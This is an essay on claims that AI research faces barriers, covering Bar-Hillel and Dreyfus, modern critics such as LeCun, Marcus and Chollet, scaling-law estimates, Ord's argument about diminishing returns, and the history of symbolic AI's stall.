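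He called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a name he took from earlier writers. The last 20 percent takes many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". In this picture, the effort required rises steeply before progress reaches a barrier, so an observer would at first see only diminishing returns.

But the barrier was narrower than the title of the appendix suggests. Bar-Hillel was willing to believe that some entire articles might contain no sentences like the one about the pen. Translations would still need a human editor if such sentences occurred only sometimes, so he recommended that researchers pair machines with editors instead of pursuing full automation. Elsewhere in the survey, he wrote that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could consistently produce high-quality translations.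 So although he spoke of every imaginable program, he evidently meant programs whose knowledge people write in by hand. Dreyfus did not think learning would overcome the barrier, because he believed that learning a language already requires the three human abilities. Translation systems that learn from examples have since become good enough to be strong evidence against his view.

Bar-Hillel proposed a test of his claim. He offered to produce printed Russian sentences that any program of the near future would turn into gibberish or, worse, into a plausible but wrong translation. Few others who have claimed a barrier in AI have proposed a test this specific.

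### The first-step fallacy

When its champions called the baseball program an important initial step, they committed what Dreyfus later called the first-step fallacy. In 2012 he described it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI from the start, which would make even the smallest improvement to a program a step forward. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and notes that Dreyfus took the term from Bar-Hillel.

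Bar-Hillel's comment on a 1959 paper by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, may be an early version of the idea. McCarthy proposed a program with common sense and worked through a simple example. In remarks reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), Bar-Hillel joked that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He had little quarrel with the general program, but the gap between it and its execution seemed so enormous that he doubted whether "even the first step in bridging this gap" had been taken.

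The fallacy is to infer from an early success that the same method will reach the goal. This is poor evidence because methods that can't reach the goal usually have early successes too. Suppose nine out of ten methods solve some easy problems, both among those that can go on to the hard ones and among those that can't. Then solving easy problems is no evidence that a method can reach the goal. A harder test can be more informative. If half the methods that can reach the goal would pass it, but only one in twenty of the others would, passing multiplies the odds that a method can reach the goal by ten.

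So the fallacy does not rule out every forecast based on past progress. A long series of successes, including some on problems that critics had specifically called impossible for the method, is much better evidence than one early demonstration. Pointing out the fallacy also does not prove that a barrier exists. An early success may really be a first step toward the goal, even if nobody can yet justify that claim. And since promising methods also run into early trouble, Dreyfus needed more evidence than that to infer that the boundary was near.

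*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists later announcements of first steps, including IBM's description of its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into cognitive systems and a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. Watson's methods did not become the basis of the leading systems, while GPT-3's direct successors can do far more than it could. The announcements were about equally premature, and readers could not have told from the wording which system would prove to be a first step.

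### Barrier claims in 2025 and 2026

Readers were sharing Dreyfus's 1965 paper again in 2026, though the debate had moved from symbolic AI to large language models. The best-known people who now say these models face a barrier are Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet. All three believe that other methods can get past it.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and in late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds an alternative to language models. In September 2026, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, in the French outlet Alliancy, quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Part of his case compares the amount of data children and language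 models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The largest models get about as much from nearly all public text. But video is highly repetitive, so equal numbers of bytes do not mean equal amounts of information. Children born blind also grow up intelligent.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, this probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that checks and corrects its work can stay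 on course for much longer, so the argument applies to only one way of using language models.

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. A system built on a language model that learned new physical skills that quickly would refute him, provided everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as a language model. Developers have added images, practice by trial and error, and outside tools to their models, so he could attribute such a system's success to the additions.

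Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the barrier is poor generalization. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), he repeated an argument he has made since the 1990s, that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and break down on cases far outside them. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This nearly reverses Dreyfus's position, since Marcus thinks today's systems are missing the symbols and rules that Dreyfus thought could never be enough.

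The article discussed an Apple study that tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models solved small versions and failed completely on large ones. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. A solver that makes a mistake on 1 percent of its moves and never corrects one would solve the seven-disc puzzle 28 percent of the time and the ten-disc puzzle almost never. A solver can therefore fail completely on large puzzles even if it has learned the rule.

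A neural network that reliably handled problems unlike anything in its training, without symbolic help, would refute Marcus's view. In July 2025 he argued that the success of models that write and run computer code supported his view, because code is symbolic. He may be right, but his argument means that progress by today's leading systems, most of which use such tools, is hardly evidence against his view. He made a more definite commitment at the end of 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The bet covers every kind of AI, so it tests his view of the pace of progress better than his view of the barrier.

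Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects to the way the field measures progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he traced the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks back to Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by people. Chollet wrote that, as a result, the field had been very successful at building systems that perform such tasks without being intelligent. Developers can achieve skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A program may keep improving at chess without making progress on this measure.

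To test the idea, Chollet created ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In a 2025 talk, *How We Get to AGI*, he said that enlarging language models about 50,000-fold had barely improved their results on the first version of ARC. He claimed this barrier for models that only apply what they learned in training. Progress came when developers let models adapt to each problem while working on it, which Chollet accepted as an advance. He had been right that the older method was not enough, but getting past the barrier required far less than a new kind of computer.

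A model that solved truly novel puzzles without any such adaptation would refute his claim about training alone. He also has a broader test, which is that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He and his colleagues keep looking for such tasks, but these are getting harder to find. On the third version of ARC, the best like-for-like score rose from under 1 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

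## The view that each further step costs more

Dreyfus expanded his paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), with a preface by Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had built the mechanical dictionary of 1954. Oettinger wrote that Dreyfus took the slow progress of AI research as a sign of "impenetrable barriers". The alternative he described was that slow progress is "the normal price for overcoming enormous technical and conceptual difficulties" on the way to certain success. Oettinger did not choose between the two explanations, but thought that new evidence from AI, psychology or neurophysiology might one day settle the question.

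His alternative makes one claim about the resources each further step requires and another about the outcome. The modern version keeps only the claim about resources.

A record of slowing progress fits both of Oettinger's readings. Suppose a program scores 27, 33, 40, 47 and 53 points out of 100 on some test after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of effort. Returns diminish steeply, because the first unit brings 27 points and the last eight together bring 6. Two formulas reproduce all five scores to the nearest point, where x is the effort so far:

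26.8 + 6.6 log₂ x

80√x / (√x + 2)

Under the logarithmic formula, every doubling of effort adds 6.6 points, and the score passes 90 after about 760 units. Under the formula with the square roots, the score never reaches 80. After 1,024 units, the score is 93 under the first formula and 75 under the second. A researcher who needs 90 points can't tell from the first five scores whether she could get there with much more effort or not at all.

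### Scaling laws

Researchers can now measure how much effort each further step takes much better than Dreyfus could, because they can train the same kind of model hundreds of times with different amounts of effort. They usually measure the result by the model's loss, or prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 5 percent, and a loss of 1.69 means 18 percent.

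In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a neural network. They found that loss, a measure of prediction error, fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power, each when the others were plentiful. The exponents were −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for text and −0.050 for computing power when divided well between model size and text.

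These exponents are very small. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Halving it again takes another factor of a million, and doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent. By the same arithmetic, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters or 1,500 times as much text.

A formula of this kind eventually gives a loss close to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every word a person will write. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

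L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. From more than 400 training runs, they estimated

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

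Chinchilla, the paper's own model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The 1.69 is irreducible, so only the last two terms, the penalties, could still fall, and they total about 0.25. With the best division of compute, both penalties are proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.15. Halving them therefore takes about 90 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a millionfold.

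The two teams also disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used a single schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's team tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

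Later work has confirmed this recommendation but made the fitted numbers look much less exact. Hoffmann's team had estimated the best balance in three ways, and the estimates diverged for large models. For a model with ten trillion parameters, the best number of training tokens was 292 trillion by one method and 1,425 trillion by another. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original error ranges were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis and got a range more than forty times as wide, but still centered on equal scaling.

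Forecasters face a worse problem when they extend a formula far beyond its data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other parameter values that match the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these formulas to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two formulas within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that Hoffmann's formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and does worse as the jump in compute grows. It is well established that each further step takes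 more compute, but how much the next large step will take is much less certain.

### Why small falls in error can matter

Users care about how well a language model performs tasks, and a small drop in loss can accompany a large improvement in performance. By Hoffmann's formula, Gopher had a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of less than 3 percent. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

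The floor explains part of this. The loss above the floor fell from 0.30 to 0.25, or by nearly a fifth, while the total loss fell by only 3 percent. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated the effect by imagining random tokens added to every text. No model can predict these tokens, so they raise every model's loss by the same amount and make every improvement look smaller, although the models are as capable as before. The researchers suggested that distance from the floor would be a better measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a large gain in ability.

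Errors also compound over long tasks. LeCun used this arithmetic to argue against language models, but it also implies that their success rate on long tasks can rise sharply as errors become rarer. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that errs once in 100 steps finishes the task 0.7 percent of the time, and one that errs once in 200 steps finishes it 8 percent of the time. Halving the error rate makes success about twelve times as likely here, but on a one-step task it would raise the success rate only from 99 to 99.5 percent.

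Lower loss does seem to go with better performance on harder skills. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models' performance after reinforcement learning with their loss after the earlier training on text. Models with lower loss performed better, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. This doesn't provide a general way to convert loss into ability, so a forecaster who knows what it takes to reach a lower loss still has to estimate how much ability will improve.

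### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case that rising compute requirements point to a slowdown. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, he rearranged Kaplan's formula to show how much compute a given accuracy requires. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows this fast. Ord pointed out that charts of AI progress often hide this growth by using a logarithmic scale for compute, which makes severe diminishing returns look like a steady straight line. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each brought an obvious improvement, but each step took about 70 times the compute of the one before.

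Ord calls AI's progress per year impressive but its progress per unit of resources poor. The leading companies progressed quickly by enormously increasing their resources, which they could do because they had started so far below what a large company can afford. But this source of progress runs out. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had halved the error by using a million times the compute. They would need another millionfold increase to halve it again, and it would probably be "game over" by the next halving.

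In a February 2026 discussion, Ord extended the argument to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). He thought the gains from both would dwindle too. He allowed that new ways of using compute might keep arriving, in which case the long-term trend would be many S-curves stacked on one another. Since nobody can count on the next new way arriving in time, he expected scaling's contribution to progress to fall by roughly half.

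The severity of the problem depends partly on the irreducible error, the floor below which loss can't fall. Ord's factor of a million is the increase in compute needed to halve the total loss in Kaplan's formula. If the floor is anywhere near 1.69, a model at 1.94 can't halve its total loss with any amount of compute, and the more relevant figure is the factor of 90 needed to halve the excess above the floor. Ord noticed that the curve in Hoffmann's paper bends, so the compute needed to lower the total loss rises even faster than a power law. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether ability follows the total loss or the excess. The case of the random tokens favors the excess.

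Another reply is that money is only one source of growth. According to the figures Ord used, training compute had been growing fourfold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. Ord objected that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing how steeply it rises with each further step. That is true, but a forecast of yearly progress depends on effective compute, which triples whether developers use three times as much compute or their algorithms need a third as much.

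*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, makes this point using an annual gain of 1.4 times from better hardware. If spending stopped growing, algorithms and hardware would still increase effective compute by a factor of 4.2 a year. With Kaplan's exponent, the loss would fall by about 7 percent a year instead of 12, so progress would slow a good deal without stopping. This calculation assumes that algorithms and chips keep improving at the same rate after spending levels off, which seems optimistic because research on both takes money and experiments.

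The same response raises the possibility of thresholds. An answer that costs $100,000 to generate would be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 answer couldn't. Ord had similarly conceded that systems able to replace much human labor could repay enormous costs. In the February discussion, another participant cited OpenAI's charts, which showed the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused a proportional rise in revenue, and thought it more likely that growing revenue had paid for the compute. On that reading, the charts don't show how much revenue further spending on compute would bring in.

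Such forecasts also tend to assume that the method won't change. An older report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, was about programs written by AI. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the share that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. On the same trend, a billion dollars would reach only about 80 percent and a trillion dollars 90. By the time the report appeared, the best result had already passed those numbers because people had found better ways to use existing models, so the cost estimates no longer applied.

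### When ideas get harder to find

New ideas may also take increasing effort to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

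A simple research production function explains how a steady trend can hide rising difficulty:

g = kS/A^β

A is the level of the technology, g its growth rate, S the number of researchers and k a constant. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, and a larger β means that they get harder faster. Suppose S grows at a steady rate n. For g to stay constant, A^β has to grow at the same rate as S. Since A^β grows at β times g, this gives

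g = n/β.

For chips, g was about 35 percent a year and n about 7 percent, so β was about 0.2. Chips improved smoothly and exponentially for four decades, and the increasing difficulty was visible only in the number of researchers.

Now suppose that the number of researchers stops growing. The technology still improves, but each improvement makes the next one harder and nobody adds staff to compensate. After t years, the growth rate has fallen to

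g₀/(1 + nt),

where g₀ is the old growth rate and n the rate at which effort had been growing. For chips, the growth rate would halve after about 14 years. The faster effort was growing before, the more abruptly progress slows. If the same formula applied to AI, and effort that had quadrupled every year suddenly leveled off, the growth rate would halve in under nine months. Nobody has shown that the formula applies to AI in this way, and budgets seldom stop growing overnight, but it explains why a field that depends on fast-growing inputs can slow without meeting any barrier.

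*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a milder case. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT appeared would then take 20 to 25 years. The slowdown would come from a change in budget, since the technical obstacles would be the same as before.

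The choice of measure affects Bloom's result too. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip density by about three million. The number of researchers rose only 18-fold, so each one was adding far more transistors at the end than at the start. The economists found falling research productivity because they measured progress as percentage growth. That makes sense for an economy, where people care about growth rates, but for AI it isn't clear whether a constant percentage, a constant number of points or something else should count as steady progress.

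### The cost of another nine

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, described improving reliability as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. By his account, each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought the team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

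Measured by the success rate, the returns appear to diminish steeply. The second nine adds nine percentage points, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.09, though each takes the same work. Like the speed of light, 100 percent is a limit that can be approached but not reached. Progress is steady when measured by failures, however, because each nine removes nine-tenths of those that remain. Halving the failure rate always takes the same additional work, about 0.3 of a nine. This is much more favorable than a scaling law, under which each halving of the excess loss multiplies the total compute by 90.

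The later nines can also matter more than the early ones. On a 1,000-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, a second nine of reliability per step makes practically no difference, but a fourth raises the success rate from 37 to 90 percent. As Karpathy pointed out, the rule explains why impressive demonstrations turn into products so slowly. A car that needs six nines is only a third of the way there when it has two. But the rule is one engineer's impression from one project, and he was counting years of a team's work, which may not follow the same pattern as compute.

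### Where the ceiling would be

If each further step takes more resources, a forecaster also wants to know where the steps end. One candidate is the irreducible error in a scaling law, which researchers have already misjudged once. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scales. If developers followed their advice, they would add training text so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. The two predictions crossed at about 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the type of language model they studied might reach its maximum performance there.

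GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the figures in *The Scaling Paradox*, and was clearly better than its predecessors. The predicted end came from the advice to add text slowly. If text instead grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, Kaplan's formula for text lets the loss fall as compute to the power −0.0475. This is almost as fast as the main trend, which has an exponent of −0.050, so the two contradict each other only at a much larger amount of compute.

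Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 and Kaplan's 1.7 may agree only by coincidence, because loss per token depends on how developers divide text into tokens. E also may not measure only the unpredictability of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that generate text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage, and found a higher irreducible loss than for ordinary language models. A property of the text alone should not depend on the model. Even a true floor would limit only the prediction of text. People's writing is unpredictable partly because they could have chosen other words, and guessing which they chose has little to do with curing a disease or proving a theorem.

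A task can have a ceiling of its own, such as a perfect score or perfect play in chess. In practice, a training method may level off well below it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the share they solved with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C the compute used so far, and M the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, and it closely predicted the second half.

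But the ceiling varied with the method. When the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. Other changes, including the order in which the model saw the problems, mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Each curve therefore describes the limit of one method, and a fairly small change to the method can move that limit.

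Even this reading may be too strong when the data stop early. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the same training runs, one that levels off and a logarithmic one that keeps rising. Both fitted the data well, as in the example of the five test scores. Which curve better predicted later measurements depended on the run and the test, and the paper concludes that the fits do not establish a long-run ceiling.

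Physics sets the outermost limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates how much effective compute could still grow:

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times | The efficiency of human learning, plus room to improve on it |
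| Chip technology | About 10⁶ times | The minimum energy needed to erase a bit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵ times | Solar energy reaching the Earth |
| Chip production in space | A further 10⁹ times | All the energy the Sun emits |

The figure for chips comes from Landauer's limit, a law of thermodynamics under which one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If an arithmetic operation on small numbers erases about ten bits, a joule is enough for at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so they could improve by a factor of about three million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow further improvement.

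The software figure is much less certain. The note estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ operations and assumes 10²⁹ for GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Software would therefore have to become 10⁵ times more efficient to match human learning. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. The table uses the middle of that range, 10¹².

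Together, the three sources on Earth allow effective compute to grow by a factor of about 10²³. At twelvefold growth a year, it would reach that limit in about 21 years, and capturing all the Sun's energy would add only eight more. The growth of effort would have to slow well before then, whether or not AI research ever meets a barrier.

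## Why symbolic AI stalled

Symbolic AI is a good test of the three views because historians can follow its whole course. Its programs succeeded early, disappointed their developers in the 1960s, found customers in the 1980s, and then lost the lead to systems that learn from data. Researchers have blamed the stall on the number of possibilities a program must search, the amount it must know about the world, and the labor of writing that knowledge down. Not all of these obstacles were barriers, and funding cuts make some of them hard to judge.

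### Combinatorial explosion

In a search that examines every possibility, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 30 in chess and 7 in checkers. If computers double in speed every two years, chess programs can therefore look one more move ahead about every ten years, and checkers programs every five or six. Papert would have called this an Economic Barrier, since a bigger budget or a few years' wait lets programs search further.

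Better ideas also move it back. A program using alpha-beta search stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. It still rates its best move exactly as an exhaustive search would. If it tries the best moves first, a six-move search in chess takes about 54,000 sequences instead of 729 million. Matching that saving with hardware would require a computer 13,500 times as fast. But the work still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 5.5 for each further move.

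Games are a mild case, because the number of legal moves stays about the same however deep the search goes. The problem is worse for a program that reasons from stored facts. Suppose it is looking for a chain of five facts that leads to a conclusion. With 100 facts there are ten billion possible chains, and with 10,000 facts there are 10²⁰. A hundred times as many facts therefore makes a blind search ten billion times as long, and computers that double in speed every two years would take 66 years to catch up. A researcher could easily mistake this slowdown for a barrier.

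### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion for AI's disappointments. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, to survey the field, and he spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey with several replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

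Lighthill approved of work on practical automation and computer models of the brain. He objected to a third kind of work, which he called building robots. By this he meant programs that imitate human abilities in a game, a puzzle or a tabletop world without doing anything useful. Supporters hoped this work would connect the other two and keep AI a single field, but he thought it was failing.

In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had quickly canceled any advantage from faster computers. Programs succeeded only when their designers put in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. Chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player, and he credited the people who wrote the formulas for scoring positions. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote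 as ever".

The mathematics supports only his claim that blind search leads to a combinatorial explosion. He based his other claim, that knowledge helps only within narrow subjects, on 25 years of small projects, which could not show what larger ones would achieve.

The experimental psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill dismissed was basic research, aimed at discovering which mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior. John McCarthy made a similar point in his review of the report, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He thought the hard problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program,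 and that programs would not learn much for themselves until researchers made progress on it.

McCarthy thus attributed the stall to a Theory Barrier, whereas Lighthill had attributed it to rising difficulty. McCarthy's diagnosis holds up better for the rest of AI than for chess, where he was too pessimistic about search. He thought master-level play would probably have to wait for programs that could handle general patterns of pieces, but programs later reached that level mainly by searching faster and deeper.

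He also criticized his own field, writing that much of its work suffered from "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without analyzing how the program works. Readers of such a paper cannot judge whether the method could go further. Every so often, someone also invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the right knowledge. The inventors of two such schemes had published predictions based on them, and the predictions had failed.

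### NP-completeness

In the early 1970s, computer scientists discovered how widespread combinatorial explosion was. One example is the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's n variables makes the whole formula true. Checking one combination is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them. With 100 variables, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

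In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into satisfiability. A year later Richard Karp showed that satisfiability can be translated into 20 other well-known problems, including versions of packing and scheduling. These problems are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. Here "fast" means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size instead of exponentially.

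Nobody has found a fast method for solving these problems or proved that none exists. If one exists, researchers face a Theory Barrier. If none exists, the obstacle is as permanent as a Turing Barrier, but a computer could still solve any of these problems given enough time. The obstacle would be how steeply the computing time rises as the problems get larger.

Many tasks in planning and reasoning are at least as hard as satisfiability, which seemed to support Lighthill. But this measure of difficulty is based on the hardest cases of each size, and most cases people care about are easier. Formulas from real engineering tasks have regularities that programs can exploit, and modern programs often solve such formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Among random formulas, the hard ones cluster around a sharp threshold.

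The theory also concerns exact answers, but a delivery company does not need the shortest possible route, and one that is a few percent longer is usually much easier to find. People cannot solve the hardest cases either. Nobody can look at a map of 500 towns and see the shortest tour, so a machine can match human ability without being able to find it.

Papert had asked whether there is a fast exact method for chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially as the board gets larger. Their proof doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size, and a program doesn't have to play perfectly to beat a champion.

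### Toy worlds

The most admired program of the period was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which conversed in English about colored blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack the blocks, questioned commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done earlier. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their faith in the field, but he explained in a postscript why he still had doubts. SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold even a slow conversation about a tabletop, and it could resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about the blocks only because the subject was so limited. He predicted that extending it to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

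Combinatorial explosion was only part of the difficulty. In a toy world, the programmer decides in advance what exists and what can happen. A block has a size, a color and a position, but it can't melt, belong to somebody or be a choking hazard. To interpret the sentence "Put the small block away before the baby comes in", a program needs facts about babies that have nothing to do with stacking. More computing power would let SHRDLU handle more blocks, but it wouldn't supply those facts, so their absence was a barrier for the program as written.

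### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that arises even in a toy world. A program that reasons by strict logic can conclude only what follows from the statements it is given. Given only the statement that painting a block red makes it red, the program can't conclude that the block is still where it was. The programmer has to add a statement that painting doesn't change a block's position, and one for every other fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 kinds of action, 1,000 kinds of fact and 5 facts changed by each action, the programmer needs 500 statements for what changes and 99,500 for what stays the same.

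The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays the same unless an action is known to change it, but this rule proved surprisingly hard to state in logic. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tested the standard versions on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a person. The logic allowed the expected ending, in which the victim dies, but it equally allowed one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason and the victim lives. Logicians had workable solutions by the 1990s, so this narrow version of the frame problem was a Theory Barrier that new ideas removed.

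Philosophers use the same name for the broader question of how a person or a machine can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant without going through them all. Bar-Hillel's reader does this effortlessly when the size of toy boxes comes to mind at the right moment. No symbolic program had a good general method for it, even with the better logic of the 1990s.

### Expert systems

Many researchers responded by giving up generality and building expert systems, such as the early program DENDRAL, which contain rules about one narrow subject. Programmers get most of these rules by interviewing specialists. In the 1980s companies bought many expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts belonged in each customer's computer. XCON began with under a thousand rules and grew to several thousand, many of which engineers had to revise as the products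 changed.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985), which announced a new project, named two limits on these systems. One was the slow work of getting knowledge into them, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. This was a People Barrier, since each rule took hours of a programmer's time and often a specialist's as well. The other was brittleness, the tendency to fail in situations the builders had not foreseen. The article quotes McCarthy's 1983 observation that expert systems usually do not recognize their own limitations. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* repeats a well-known story from a magazine article, in which a system approved a car loan for an eighteen-year-old who claimed twenty years of work experience.

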